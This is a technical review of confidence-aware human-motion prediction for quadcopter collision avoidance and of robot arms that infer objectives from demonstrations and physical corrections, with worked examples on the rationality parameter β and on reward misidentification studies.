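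The planner has to keep the quadcopter out of a 30-centimetre square centred on the person, at any altitude. Because the quadcopter will not follow its planned path exactly, the planner enlarges the square by the largest possible deviation. It calculates this deviation in advance with an earlier method called FaSTrack. For each point on a candidate path, the planner adds up the predicted probabilities of all the positions of the person that would put the quadcopter inside the enlarged square at that moment. It rejects any point where the total exceeds 1%, and it keeps replanning as new observations arrive.

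### Tests on recorded walks

Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people in three settings. They then replayed each recording while a simulated quadcopter flew through the same space, and measured how close it came to the person and how long it took. They compared a quadcopter using the adaptive method with two whose β stayed fixed, one at 0.05 and the other at 10.

When people walked straight to the known goal, all three methods were about equally safe and fast. When people had to walk round the coffee spill, the adaptive quadcopter almost always kept a safe distance and arrived sooner than the other two, which both came closer to people. In the third setting, people walked to two known goals and then back to their starting point, which was not on the robot's list of goals. All three methods kept similar minimum distances from people, but the adaptive quadcopter was several seconds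 faster.

These results suggest that estimating β does little harm when the model is right and can help when it is wrong. But the two fixed values were deliberately extreme, so the tests do not show how much better the adaptive method is than a well-chosen intermediate value. The people were also recorded without a quadcopter present, so they could not respond to one.

The researchers also flew a real quadcopter around a person. The journal version, *Confidence-aware motion prediction for real-time collision avoidance* (Fridovich-Keil, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020), also ends with a real flight, in which the quadcopter safely shares a space with someone on foot. It analyses the method's safety through its connection to reachability analysis, the study of which states a moving system can reach.

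### What the 1% depends on

The 2018 paper claims that its paths are collision-free with arbitrarily high probability, but Fridovich-Keil and colleagues claim this only "to a good approximation".

However the person moves, FaSTrack bounds the quadcopter's worst-case deviation from its path, provided that disturbances such as wind stay within the limits assumed in the calculation. The rest of the guarantee depends on the predictions. Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that any theoretical guarantee is tied to its model. The 1% collision risk is therefore the risk according to the robot's model of the person, and it matches the true risk only if the predictions are calibrated. Researchers were still investigating how much this matters in 2026, when *Chance-Constrained MPPI under State and Dynamic Object Prediction Uncertainty* used simulated pedestrians to examine how calibration affects the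 safety of planners that limit collision probability.

The planner limits the model's estimate of the risk to 1% at each moment, not over the whole flight. Calculating the risk of a whole path would require considering every route the person might take, which is too slow for real-time planning, so the planner uses the risk at the most dangerous moment. A path with a 0.9% risk at each of 20 moments would pass. Its total risk would also be 0.9% if the same possible routes caused the danger every time, but it could be as high as 18% if different routes caused it at each moment. Fisac and colleagues accept that the approximation is optimistic and rely on constant replanning to correct it.

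They also assume that the person does not react to the robot. This is usually conservative, since people tend to avoid collisions, but it ignores the robot's effect on where she walks. *Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models* (Tian, Sun and colleagues, 2021) uses a model in which the person and the robot influence each other. The robot infers how closely she follows this model and uses that to narrow down what she might do next.

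### What low confidence leaves out

A low β shows that the model is predicting badly, but not why. The person may be avoiding a spill, walking to a place that is not on the list, looking for something she has lost or pacing while on the phone. In all these cases, the robot predicts that she will move more or less at random. But if she is walking to an unlisted door, a better model could predict her path quite precisely.

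β can also stay high when the model is wrong. If the person is heading for an unlisted place directly behind a listed one, her steps fit the model perfectly until she passes the listed goal. And by the formula for Q, standing still costs her nothing, because the step has no length and the remaining distance does not change. If she stops for a long conversation, the robot has little reason to lower β.

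A wide prediction can also make the robot fly unsafely or leave it unable to move. Suppose the prediction were spread evenly over the quadcopter's flying area, which is 3.66 metres square. The chance that the person is in any particular 30-centimetre square would be 0.67%, which is below the 1% limit, so the planner would accept any path, including one straight through her. If the allowance for tracking error enlarged the square to more than about 37 centimetres, the chance would exceed 1% everywhere and the planner would reject every path. Real predictions are not this even, but spreading the probability might help to explain why the quadcopter with β fixed at 0.05 came closer to people in the spill test than the adaptive one did, although one would expect low confidence to make it keep a greater distance.

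Fisac and colleagues recognise a trade-off between safety and being able to move at all, and let the designer decide how much risk is acceptable. In a narrow corridor the trade-off can be severe. *Prediction uncertainty-aware planning using deep ensembles and trajectory optimisation* (2025) compared a planner that treated the uncertain region around pedestrians as strictly forbidden with two planners that used softer rules. With a single pedestrian, the strict planner took 16.8 seconds to get through, while the others took 6.8 and 7.2 seconds. With several pedestrians it was again the slowest, but it stayed at least 0.42 metres away from them, while the others came within 0.28 and 0.18 metres. In closed spaces, the strict planner sometimes found no path or ended in a collision.

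### Ruling out only the unlikely steps

Another approach, robust control, is to plan for everything the person could do instead of estimating how probable it is. In its pure form, the robot avoids every position she could physically reach, which may leave it nowhere to go in a small room. *A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Framework for Predicting and Analyzing Human Motion* (Bansal, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2019) proposes a compromise. The robot uses its model of the person only to separate her likely steps, whose probability is above a threshold δ, from the unlikely ones. It discards the unlikely steps and treats the rest as equally possible. It also works out how each step would change its belief, since this affects which steps count as likely later. The prediction is the set of all positions she could reach by likely steps.

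The probability of a path is the product of the probabilities of its steps, so if each of ten steps is half as probable as the best step, the path is about a thousand times less probable than the best path. A robot that avoids only the most probable positions may ignore where that path leads, but the method of Bansal and colleagues includes it as long as the probability of each step is above the threshold.

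In their test, the robot expected a person to walk to one of two goals, but the person walked straight between them. The robot collided with the person in simulation when it used an ordinary Bayesian prediction. The new method included the space straight ahead in its prediction, and the robot avoided the collision. They also demonstrated the scenarios with a wheeled robot and a real person. The Bayesian predictor in this example was uncertain about the goal but assumed a fixed amount of randomness in the person's steps, so the comparison does not show that a robot that also estimated β would have collided.

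The method's guarantee is also conditional. The prediction covers every position the person can reach by steps that are likely given her true intention, provided that all such steps are also likely under the robot's current belief. Her true goal need not be on the list, but the model must still be good enough to distinguish what she might do from what she would not. A higher δ gives the robot more room but makes the guarantee's condition harder to satisfy.

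Bansal and colleagues also used their framework to calculate how long a wrong belief can last. In their example, the robot starts out 90% sure that a person moves at random, but she is walking roughly straight ahead. The robot needs between 3.2 and 11.2 seconds to become 90% sure of the truth. It takes longest if she keeps veering by 15 degrees, which is just likely enough under the correct hypothesis. A robot that has wrongly lost confidence in its model may therefore stay cautious for several seconds.

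The two approaches can work together. *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions* (2022) applies model confidence to Trajectron++, a neural network that predicts the movements of road users, and uses the result to adjust the set of positions that another car might reach. In one scene, a self-driving car approaches a junction at 21 metres per second with the right of way, and another driver fails to stop. The network predicts that the other car will stay where it is because the cars around it have stopped. The self-driving car detects a possible collision 47.8 metres before the stop line when it uses model confidence, but only 5.83 metres before the line when it doesn't, and then it crashes despite braking as hard as it can. Stopping from that speed within 47.8 metres takes a deceleration of about 4.6 m/s², which is hard but ordinary braking, while stopping within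 5.83 metres would take about 38 m/s², far more than normal tyres can provide.

### Several people in one room

In *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation*, Lu, Bui and colleagues (2026) extend the quadcopter work to a more crowded space. They use the same kind of joint belief over β and the goal, but calculate the predictions by simulation. The computer draws 8,192 pairs of a goal and a β from the current belief and, for each pair, simulates a person walking accordingly. A graphics processor runs these simulations in parallel and can update one person's prediction about 125 times a second. This is up to 300 times faster than a plain version of the same program on an ordinary processor.

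Lu and colleagues tested the system with a wheeled robot in a 9.6 by 5.4 metre room with up to five people. At first the predictions filled most of the free space, and the robot was too cautious around several people, so they added information about how people behave. If the camera showed that a person was standing still, the program ruled out fast steps, and when someone left a goal, it reset the belief to an even spread. The robot could then move among the people, at an average of 0.7 metres per second with one planner and at up to 1.1 with another.

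Some near misses still occurred, which Lu and colleagues attribute to errors in tracking people and to mismatches between the model and what people did. People also often changed course in response to the robot, which the model did not include. Faster computation lets the robot notice a bad prediction sooner, but it does not give the model new explanations for how people move. To reduce the near misses, Lu and colleagues suggest adding reachability-based methods such as FaSTrack, which the original quadcopter already used.

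## A robot arm learning from demonstrations

The quadcopter had to predict where a person would go, but it already knew its own task. A robot arm that learns from demonstrations has to work out what the person wants and then do it on its own, so a wrong conclusion affects everything it does afterwards. Bobu and colleagues applied the idea of estimating β to this problem. They used a seven-joint arm whose motors only cancelled its weight during a demonstration, so that a person could move it freely by hand.

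The task was to carry a cup of coffee from a high shelf to a spot just above a table, past a laptop. The robot's cost function had three features, each summed over the steps of the path: efficiency (the arm's squared speed), distance from the table, and a laptop penalty, max(0, L − distance from the laptop). Any path that stays at least L away from the laptop has a laptop cost of zero, whereas the table cost keeps falling the sooner the cup comes down. This difference explains much of what the experiments found.

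### A joint belief about the objective and the fit

The robot keeps a probability b(θ, β) for every pair of an objective θ and a situational confidence β. After each demonstration x, it updates them all with Bayes' rule:

$$b'(\theta,\beta) = \frac{P(x \mid \theta,\beta)\; b(\theta,\beta)}{\sum_{\theta',\beta'} P(x \mid \theta',\beta')\; b(\theta',\beta')}$$

Here P(x | θ, β) is the probability of the path under the Boltzmann model. Suppose there are only four paths, with costs 0, 1, 3 and 2 under objective A and 2, 0, 3 and 1 under objective B. The robot considers three values of β and gives all six pairs of objective and β the same prior. The table shows its belief after a demonstration of the first path, which is the best under A, and after a demonstration of the third, which is the worst under both objectives.

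| Demonstration | Objective | β = 0.1 | β = 1 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First path | A | 0.13 | 0.29 | 0.44 |
| First path | B | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| Third path | A | 0.43 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Third path | B | 0.43 | 0.07 | 0.00 |

After the first path, the most probable pair is A with the highest β. After the third, A and B are equally probable, and nearly all the probability is on the lowest β.

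Estimating β also keeps the robot from drawing strong conclusions from small differences between bad explanations. If the third path had a cost of 2.5 under B instead of 3, a robot with β fixed at 10 would favour B by about 148 to 1 after seeing it. With the joint belief, the odds would be only about 1.1 to 1.

This happens because most of the probability is on β = 0.1, which is close to 0, the value at which a demonstration doesn't change the robot's belief about θ. The more probability the robot puts on low values of β, the less a demonstration changes its belief about the objective.

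The robot can use the belief to choose the path with the lowest expected cost. Because the cost is a weighted sum of features, this is the same as planning with the average weights. If no objective explains the demonstration, the average stays close to the prior average, so the robot behaves almost as if it had seen no demonstration.

### Why the weights need a fixed length

Bobu and colleagues allow only weight vectors θ of length one, because doubling θ and halving β leaves the Boltzmann formula unchanged. The direction of θ then represents how the person trades off the features, and β represents how closely she follows that trade-off. They note that this is equivalent to letting θ have any length and using that length as β.

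Even with this restriction, the meaning of β depends on how the features are scaled. If the designer measured distances in centimetres instead of metres, a cost made up only of distances would be 100 times larger and the best-fitting β would be 100 times smaller. Two objectives with weights of the same length can also be hard to compare if one feature varies much more between paths than the other, so the designer has to put the features on similar scales too. In *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022) normalise each feature their robot learns from people for a similar reason, so that the weights show relative importance.

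Recent work still needs a convention like this. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker and colleagues limit the weight vector's length to at most one. This caps the scale but does not fix its value, since a short vector can have the same effect as a low β.

### 1,500 paths, 19 objectives and nine values of β

The robot cannot do these calculations exactly, because the Boltzmann formula requires an integral over every path the arm could take and Bayes' rule requires another over every θ and β. Bobu and colleagues instead use finite lists of paths, θ values and β values.

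They let each of the three objective weights be 0, 0.5 or 1 and rescale every combination to length one, which leaves 19 different vectors. None has a negative weight, so the robot cannot represent a wish to keep the cup high above the table. They use nine values for β (0.01, 0.03, 0.1 and so on up to 100). The belief is therefore a grid of 171 probabilities, all equal at the start.

To represent the possible paths, they draw random unit-length weight vectors, use an optimiser to find the best path for each, and collect 1,500 paths. They concede that this sampling method has no theoretical justification, but report that it works well in practice.

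The choice of paths matters because a Boltzmann probability depends on the alternatives. *LESS is More* (2020) gives the example of a person choosing between a path on the left and an equally good one on the right, each with a probability of one half under the model. Adding two more paths on the right, both similar to the one already there, lowers the probability of going left to one quarter, although nothing about the person has changed. Many of the arm's 1,500 paths may be nearly identical, because different weights often lead to almost the same best path, and the sum counts each of them separately.

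### When the robot raises a flag

For a robot that can stop and ask for clarification, Bobu and colleagues propose a simple rule. The robot finds the most probable β for each objective and raises a flag if all of them are below a threshold ε:

$$\arg\max_{\beta}\; b'(\beta \mid \theta) < \epsilon \quad \text{for every } \theta$$

With a threshold of 0.5, the robot in the four-path example would raise a flag after the third path but not after the first. The most probable β for objective B is 0.1 in both cases, but for objective A it is 10 after the first path. One objective that fits is enough to prevent a flag, which makes sense because only one objective in the space has to be right. But each objective the designer adds also gives the rule another chance to miss a misfit.

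Because β has no universal meaning, neither does ε. Bobu and colleagues suggest setting ε with a few simulated demonstrations like those they use as illustrations. In one, an optimiser produced the ideal path for staying near the table, and the robot inferred the right weights with the highest β on its list. In another, the ideal path kept the cup away from the person's body, but distance from the body was not among the robot's features. The robot spread the probability almost evenly over the objectives, mostly at the lowest values of β. When a real person demonstrated staying near the table, the robot again found the right weights, but with a lower β and less certainty.

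The threshold must be below the β of an ordinary clumsy demonstration and above the β of an unexplained one. Simulated ideal paths are a poor guide to the β of clumsy demonstrations because they contain no clumsiness. The estimate for unexplained demonstrations depends on a missing feature that the designer thought of, and a feature that nobody thought of may produce a higher β.

### Four scenarios with twelve people

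Bobu and colleagues then let 12 people practise before asking them to guide the arm in each of four scenarios. The researchers told people which feature to prioritise, so the researchers knew whether it was one of the robot's three features. They computed the belief from each demonstration alone and then from all 12 together. They judged the results by examining these beliefs and did not report how often the flag rule would have been right.

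In the first scenario, people had to keep the cup away from the laptop, and the robot had a feature for this. Ten of the 12 demonstrations gave a high β with the right weights. The other two came too close to the laptop. For the best single demonstration, the belief peaked at β = 100, but for all 12 together it peaked at about 1.

A simplified calculation shows how two poor demonstrations can have such a large effect. Suppose half of the sampled paths cross the laptop's radius at a cost of 1 and the other half avoid it at a cost of 0. If all 12 people avoided it, the likelihood of the laptop objective would keep rising with β. If two of them crossed it, the likelihood is highest when the model expects one path in six to do so:

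$$\frac{e^{-\beta}}{1+e^{-\beta}} = \frac{1}{6}, \quad \text{so} \quad \beta = \ln 5 \approx 1.6$$

The best-fitting value on the robot's list is then 1. At β = 100, the two poor demonstrations would multiply the likelihood by e⁻²⁰⁰, and the ten good ones could not make up for that. The estimate also depends strongly on the sampled paths. If nine-tenths of them had crossed the radius, the same 12 demonstrations would have given a β of about 3.8, because avoiding the laptop would have looked more deliberate.

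As β fell, the probability of the right objective rose. The belief was more concentrated on the correct weights with all 12 demonstrations than with the best demonstration alone. The robot was right to become more certain about which objective was best and less certain that people were following it closely.

In the second scenario, people had to keep the cup away from their own bodies, but the robot had no feature for this. As intended, the robot's belief was spread over all 19 objectives at low values of β, and combining the 12 demonstrations moved even more probability to the lowest values.

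The third scenario had the same instruction but a different starting position for the person. Some people now demonstrated a path that avoided both their bodies and the laptop. From one of these demonstrations, the robot inferred with high confidence that the person wanted to avoid the laptop. Other people demonstrated the shortest path that avoided their bodies, ignoring the laptop, and from one of these the robot had low confidence in every objective. When Bobu and colleagues combined all 12 demonstrations, β was low overall, though somewhat higher for the laptop objective than for the others.

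In the fourth scenario, people had to keep the cup close to the table, and the robot had a feature for the cup's distance from the table. The feature adds up this distance at every step, so the best path lowers the cup at once and then moves it along just above the table. Most people lowered it gradually, which the robot treated as noise. From a single demonstration, the robot favoured several objectives with a large weight on the table feature, but none clearly over the others. From all 12 demonstrations together, it inferred the right objective, with a reasonably high β.

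### Missed misfits and false alarms

In the third scenario, the robot can fail to detect that its hypotheses leave out what the person cares about. If she guides the arm away from her body along a path that also goes around the laptop, her demonstration is perfect under the laptop objective. So is a demonstration from someone who cares only about the laptop, and no threshold can separate the two.

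Bobu and colleagues regard the robot's inference in this case as reasonable, since it can do its original task using another feature. That holds only while the two features are correlated. If someone moved the laptop to the other side of the table, the robot would avoid it there and might carry the coffee right past the person. *Detecting Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Robot Learning from Human Input* (Bobu, 2020), a short summary of the work, states that poorly explained demonstrations always led to low β for every objective. That is true of the second scenario but not the third.

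The opposite error is a false alarm, in which the right objective is on the list but the demonstration looks too poor to fit it. This could happen in the fourth scenario, or with the two demonstrations in the first that came too close to the laptop. A lower threshold would prevent some false alarms, but more real misfits would go undetected. More demonstrations can also help. In the fourth scenario they made it possible to identify the right weights, although β cannot rise very far if everyone departs from the ideal path in the same way.

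An alarm in the fourth scenario may also be partly justified. If nearly everyone who wants the cup near the table lowers it gradually, the designer's formula may not quite match what people mean by staying near the table. A low β can't show whether the person, the feature or the Boltzmann model of her choices is at fault.

### Do richer hypothesis spaces hide misfits?

Bobu and colleagues consider undetected misfits the biggest limitation of their method, and expect them to be more common in more expressive hypothesis spaces. An unexpected demonstration will often fit none of 19 objectives. But a neural network can represent such a vast range of cost functions that one may always fit, and the robot will then mistake the remaining error for slight noise. They conclude that detecting misfits in such spaces requires many varied demonstrations, so that no single wrong objective can explain them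 all.

A rough calculation supports the argument but suggests that variety matters much more than numbers. Suppose a wrong objective has a 20% chance of explaining any one demonstration, independently of the others. With 19 wrong objectives, the chance that at least one explains a single demonstration is about 99%, but the chance that at least one explains three in a row is only 14%. With a million wrong objectives, the chance that at least one explains ten in a row is about 10%. Going from 19 wrong objectives to a million therefore requires only about seven more demonstrations.

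But this depends on the demonstrations being independent. If everyone starts from the same place with the laptop in the same position, an objective that explains the first demonstration will probably explain the next one too. If all 12 people in the third scenario had gone round the laptop, the combined β would have stayed high. Another hundred demonstrations of the same kind would not have lowered it, but moving the laptop once might have.

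The argument does not apply to a hypothesis space that contains every possible function of the arm's path and surroundings. Such a space always contains a function that makes all the demonstrated paths optimal, so the fit is perfect no matter how many demonstrations there are or how varied they are. A robot with such a space would need to prefer simpler objectives or test its objective on demonstrations it had not learned from.

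Even a test on new data can fail to reveal a model's errors if the data come from the same conditions as the training data. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained neural networks to predict which of two simulated robot trajectories had the higher true reward. They used the Bradley-Terry model, the Boltzmann model for a choice between two options. In three tasks, after training on 52,326 comparisons, the networks predicted 93% to 98% of new comparisons correctly. Tien and colleagues then trained robots to maximise the learned rewards.

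An arm trained on a learned reward to reach a target succeeded 10% of the time, compared with 83% for one trained on the true reward. It had learned to fold up and spin. With learned rewards, a feeding robot succeeded 60% of the time instead of 99%, and a robot that had to scratch an itch succeeded 1% of the time instead of 97%. In the feeding task, nearly all the training trajectories approached the person's mouth from the front, so moving the spoon further in that direction usually brought it closer to the mouth. The learned reward was therefore higher when the spoon moved past the mouth and behind the person's head. This is the same kind of error as when the arm confused the body with the laptop, but here the network had all the information it needed to avoid it.

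Tien and colleagues also compared a larger network with a smaller one by measuring how far each network's learned reward function was from the true one, with zero meaning the two were equivalent. On the training data, the larger network's reward was slightly closer to the true one (0.21 against 0.23). In the situations that the trained robots got into, it was further away (0.71 against 0.60). One comparison does not establish a rule, but this result would be expected if richer models make misfits harder to detect on the training data and produce larger errors elsewhere.

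More data of the same kind helped much more in some tasks than in others. Increasing the number of comparisons from 780 to 52,326 raised the feeding robot's success rate from 6% to 60%, but the reaching arm's only from 4% to 10%. When the task was to make a simulated animal run, 7,140 comparisons were enough to learn roughly the right reward. Tien and colleagues think this is because the true reward is simple and depends almost entirely on forward speed.

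In another experiment, Tien and colleagues hid a feature that mattered, which is closer to what happened with the body and the arm. They removed all information about the food from the reward network's input in the feeding task. The resulting robot brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food, and it succeeded 4% of the time, compared with 97% when the network had the information. The learned reward relied too heavily on the distance between spoon and mouth, and also on a joint angle and some arm movements unrelated to the true reward. This time the learned reward was far from the true one even on the training data. But they could detect this only by comparing it with the true reward, which a robot learning from a person doesn't have.

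These experiments used comparisons and did not estimate β, so they test the argument only indirectly. Results with demonstrations are more limited. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (2020), Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues trained a neural network on up to ten expert demonstrations from varied starting points. Its error did not fall steadily as they added demonstrations, and they thought it probably overfitted. They say that much more data might solve this but would require more work from the person. None of these experiments measured how many demonstrations a robot with a neural cost function would need before a low β could reveal a missing feature. In 2022, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues described how to estimate β from demonstrations, but their own implementation estimated it from physical corrections.

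## A robot arm corrected by hand

A robot that learns from demonstrations can do its calculations after the person has finished, but a correction arrives in the middle of a task. If a person pushes the arm while it is carrying a cup, the robot has to work out what she wants quickly enough to change the rest of the movement.

Many robots that work near people would give way to the push and then return to their planned path, so she would have to keep pushing. In *Physical Interaction as Communication*, Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021) argue that a deliberate push is evidence that the robot has the wrong objective. Their robot changes its feature weights after each push and replans the rest of the task. In one of their user studies, participants preferred robots that learned this way.

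A push is hard to learn from because it changes many things at once. In an example from *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026), a person who drags an arm away from a laptop also moves it away from the table edge, lengthens its path and alters its posture. A robot that learns from all these changes will pick up preferences she never meant to express, which Losey and colleagues call unintended learning. They propose updating only the feature she was most likely trying to correct.

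That remedy assumes the robot has the feature she cares about. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) describes a person who pushes the arm away from her body when the robot has no feature for that distance. Her push also happens to bring the cup closer to the table, so the robot learns to stay near the table. Restricting the robot to one feature per push would not prevent this, because it might choose the table feature.

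The robot therefore needs to judge whether any of its features can explain the push. A joint belief over θ and β would let it do this, but computing that belief takes too long. Six features with ten possible weights each and nine values of β would give nine million combinations, and for each one the robot would have to consider all the other pushes the person could have made. Bobu and colleagues wanted the robot to learn and replan 60 times a second, which leaves about 17 milliseconds for each update.

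### From a push to a value of β

Their faster method assumes that a person first decides how the features should change and then makes that change with as little effort as possible. If she uses much more effort than the change requires, she was probably trying to do something else.

The robot starts by estimating the path she wants. It bends its planned path x_R in the direction of the push:

$$x_D = x_R + \mu A^{-1}\tilde u$$

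The push u is a list of torques (turning forces) that the person applies at the arm's joints. The longer list ũ has an entry for every moment of the path, equal to u at the moment of the push and zero at all others. The matrix A⁻¹ spreads the push smoothly over neighbouring moments, and μ sets how far the path bends.

The robot then computes the features of the bent path, Φ(x_D), and compares them with those of the planned path, Φ(x_R). Next, an optimiser searches for u\*, the smallest push that would have produced the same features as the person's push. The estimate of β is

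$$\hat\beta = \frac{k}{2\lambda\left(\lVert u\rVert^2 - \lVert u^*\rVert^2\right)}$$

Here |u|² is the sum of the squared torques, k is the number of torques in a push (seven for this arm), and λ sets how much the person minds effort compared with the features. The term in brackets is the effort she wasted, so β̂ is higher when she wastes less.

The formula comes from the Boltzmann model, with a cost of θ·Φ(x_D) + λ|u|². All pushes that lead to the same features have the same θ·Φ(x_D), whatever the weights are. That term cancels when the robot compares such pushes with each other, so it can estimate β without knowing θ. Only the effort remains. After a Gaussian approximation to the integral over alternative pushes, the log likelihood of β is

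$$\tfrac{k}{2}\log\beta \;-\; \beta\lambda\left(\lVert u\rVert^2 - \lVert u^*\rVert^2\right) + \text{constant}$$

and β̂ is the value that maximises it. Under the same approximation, a person with a given β has an average excess cost of k/(2β), so β̂ is the value for which her actual excess would be average.

When k = 7, λ = 1 and a push has |u|² = 25, β̂ depends on the squared size of the smallest push that would have had the same effect. If that squared size is 24, the wasted effort is 1 and β̂ is 3.5. If it is 4, the wasted effort is 21 and β̂ is about 0.17. For small pushes, the features change roughly in proportion to the push, so these numbers correspond to angles. The first push is about 12 degrees from the most efficient direction, and the second is about 66 degrees from it.

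β̂ also depends on how hard the person pushes. Doubling the force in the same direction quadruples the waste, so the push that was 12 degrees off would have a β̂ of only 0.88. A gentle push with |u|² = 1 that was 66 degrees off would have a β̂ of about 4.2. The gentle push does little harm because it barely changes the features, but the robot may discount a firm and fairly accurate push more than it should.

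### From β to a change in the objective

The robot still needs to know which values of β̂ are typical of pushes it can explain. Bobu and colleagues collected pushes from people whom they had told what to correct, so they could label each push. They write E = 1 if the robot's features can explain a push and E = 0 if they can't. They computed β̂ for the pushes and fitted a chi-squared distribution, a skewed curve over positive numbers, to each group. If both values of E are equally likely beforehand, the probability that a new push is explainable is

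$$P(E=1\mid\hat\beta) = \frac{P(\hat\beta\mid E=1)}{P(\hat\beta\mid E=1)+P(\hat\beta\mid E=0)}$$

For example, if the curve for explained pushes were nine times as high at 3.5 as the curve for unexplained ones, the probability would be 0.9. If it were only a quarter as high at 0.17, the probability would be 0.2. (These ratios are invented.)

The robot then updates its estimate of the objective, θ̂:

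$$\hat\theta' = \hat\theta - \alpha\, w\,\big(\Phi(x_D)-\Phi(x_R)\big), \qquad w = \frac{\Gamma_1}{\Gamma_1+\Gamma_0}$$

The step size α sets how much the robot can learn from one push, and w is a number between zero and one that scales the step. Writing ΔΦ for the feature change Φ(x_D) − Φ(x_R), the two terms in w are

$$\Gamma_1 = P(E=1\mid\hat\beta)\,e^{-\hat\theta'\cdot\Delta\Phi}, \qquad \Gamma_0 = P(E=0\mid\hat\beta)\left(\tfrac{\nu}{\pi}\right)^{k/2}e^{-\nu\lVert\Delta\Phi\rVert^2}$$

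Γ₁ is larger when the push lowers the cost under the new weights θ̂′. Γ₀ models the feature change as random scatter around the planned path, and a higher ν means narrower scatter. So w is the probability that the push is explainable, given β̂ and the feature change. Because θ̂′ appears on both sides of the equation, the robot has to solve it numerically.

Suppose the robot's weight on distance from the table is 0.2, α is 0.5, and a push reduces the distance feature by 0.6. If the feature change is equally probable under both values of E, w equals the probability computed from β̂. The weight rises to 0.47 if w = 0.9, but only to 0.26 if w = 0.2.

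If the robot assumes that every push is explainable, P(E = 0 | β̂) is always zero and w is always one. The update is then the older rule:

$$\hat\theta' = \hat\theta - \alpha\,\big(\Phi(x_D)-\Phi(x_R)\big)$$

In the example, this would raise the weight to 0.5 after either push. Bobu and colleagues illustrate the difference with a robot whose only feature was distance from the table. A person was trying to turn the cup upright. Under the older rule, the robot changed its table weight after pushes that had nothing to do with the table, and its path oscillated. With β̂, the weight changed much less and the path stayed smooth. The robot did not learn to keep the cup upright in either case.

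The 2018 conference version uses the same method with different terms and notation. In it, Bobu and colleagues called β the rationality coefficient and described pushes as relevant or irrelevant. They later described them as pushes the robot could explain well or poorly. The 2018 estimator had no λ, which is equivalent to setting λ to one in the later formula. The 2018 paper does use λ for three different settings, including the one later called ν. Some of its exponents also have the wrong sign. As printed, they would make harder pushes more probable, and the formula for β̂ would give the least likely value of β. The 2020 version has the right signs and reaches the same formula, apart from λ.

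### Pushes with known intentions

The labelled pushes came from 12 people. The arm carried a cup along a fixed path without learning, and each person intervened once during the movement. Bobu and colleagues told them to correct the cup's distance from the table, its distance from the person or its angle. The researchers then calculated what β̂ would have been if the robot had known only some of these features. The same push could therefore count as explained or unexplained, depending on which features they assumed the robot knew.

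β̂ was significantly higher for explained pushes (F(1,521) = 9.91, p = 0.0017). For unexplained pushes it was close to zero, while for explained ones it had a higher mean and varied much more, since some people pushed more accurately than others. Unexplained pushes still changed the features that the robot did know about, so a robot using the older rule would have learned from them.

The difference in averages doesn't mean that β̂ reliably classifies a single push. An F value of 9.91 with 521 residual degrees of freedom converts to the label explaining about 2% of the variation in β̂, after allowing for the other factors. This measure is crude for such skewed data, but it suggests that the two groups overlap considerably. The 521 must also reflect many estimates per person, because only 12 people took part. When the groups overlap, it is sensible to use a probability instead of a strict cut-off,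 so that a doubtful push can still have some effect.

### Correcting the arm while it learns

In the user study, 12 people corrected the arm as it learned. In two of the four tasks, the arm carried the cup too high above the table, and in the other two it held the cup at the wrong angle. For each fault, the robot had the relevant feature in one task but not the other. Every participant did all four tasks with both methods, in random order and without knowing how the methods worked. They had one practice round and two recorded rounds per task.

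Before each task, the researchers showed participants the faulty path and the path to teach. Because everyone was teaching the same objective, the researchers could measure regret, here the difference in features between the ideal path and the actual one. When the robot lacked the relevant feature, the researchers also told participants to correct any other unwanted changes, which gave the older method a chance to recover from unintended learning.

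The new method significantly reduced regret for unexplained corrections (p = 0.001) but made no significant difference for explained ones (p = 0.9991). Bobu and colleagues also added up how far the weights moved during learning, since a long path suggests that the weights kept changing direction. The path was shorter with the new method for unexplained corrections (p = 0.0025), but there was no significant difference for explained ones (p = 0.1584).

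With a p-value of 0.9991, the average difference between the methods must have been tiny compared with the variation between trials. This does not prove that the methods are equally good at learning from explained corrections. To show that, the researchers would have to say in advance how large a difference would matter and then rule it out.

Participants reported less unintended learning with the new method (p = 0.0046), on a scale that included statements such as having to undo their own corrections. Their ratings of whether the robot completed the task as they wanted (p = 0.348) and whether it understood what they wanted (p = 0.46) did not differ significantly between the methods. The new method had little room to improve these ratings, because a robot without a feature for the cup's angle can't learn to hold the cup upright under either method. The new method can only help the robot avoid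 making other parts of the task worse.

### Calibration, settings and the number of features

The method needs labelled pushes for every feature, and to collect them someone has to tell people what to correct. The examples of unexplained pushes come from features that the designer knows about and has temporarily removed from the robot's list. As with the threshold for demonstrations, a feature nobody has thought of might not produce similar values. The user study didn't test this, because its two faults involved features from the calibration study.

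Calibration makes the choice of λ unimportant, provided the robot uses the same λ afterwards, because changing it rescales every β̂ equally. The choice of ν needs more care. Bobu and colleagues point out that Γ₀ goes to zero if ν is either very small or very large. The robot then learns fully from every push and loses the protection. They recommend adjusting ν on the labelled pushes, but had no automatic way to do it.

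The formula for w has a related weakness when feature changes are large. Take a single feature with ν = 1, a probability of 0.2 that the push is explainable, and a weight close to zero. If the push changes the feature by 0.5, w is about 0.36. If it changes the feature by 2, w is about 0.96, because random scatter is very unlikely to produce such a large change. So someone who pushes hard because of a missing feature could still cause a lot of unintended learning. How often this happens depends on ν and the scale of the features.

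Adding features creates another problem. With seven torques and seven independent features, usually only the person's own push, or one very close to it, would produce exactly the same change in all the features. Almost no effort would be wasted, so β̂ would be very high for nearly every push. Bobu and colleagues estimate β̂ separately for each feature because people often change several features by accident. This also avoids the problem and keeps the amount of computation proportional to the number of features.

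But people can also change two features on purpose. Suppose someone lowers the cup and turns it upright in one push, and the squared effort, |u|² = 25, is divided equally between two perpendicular directions. Each feature accounts for only half of the squared effort, so β̂ is 0.28 for both. The robot might discount the push even though it has both features. The experiments used only a few features and gave participants one fault to correct at a time, so they provide little evidence about either problem.

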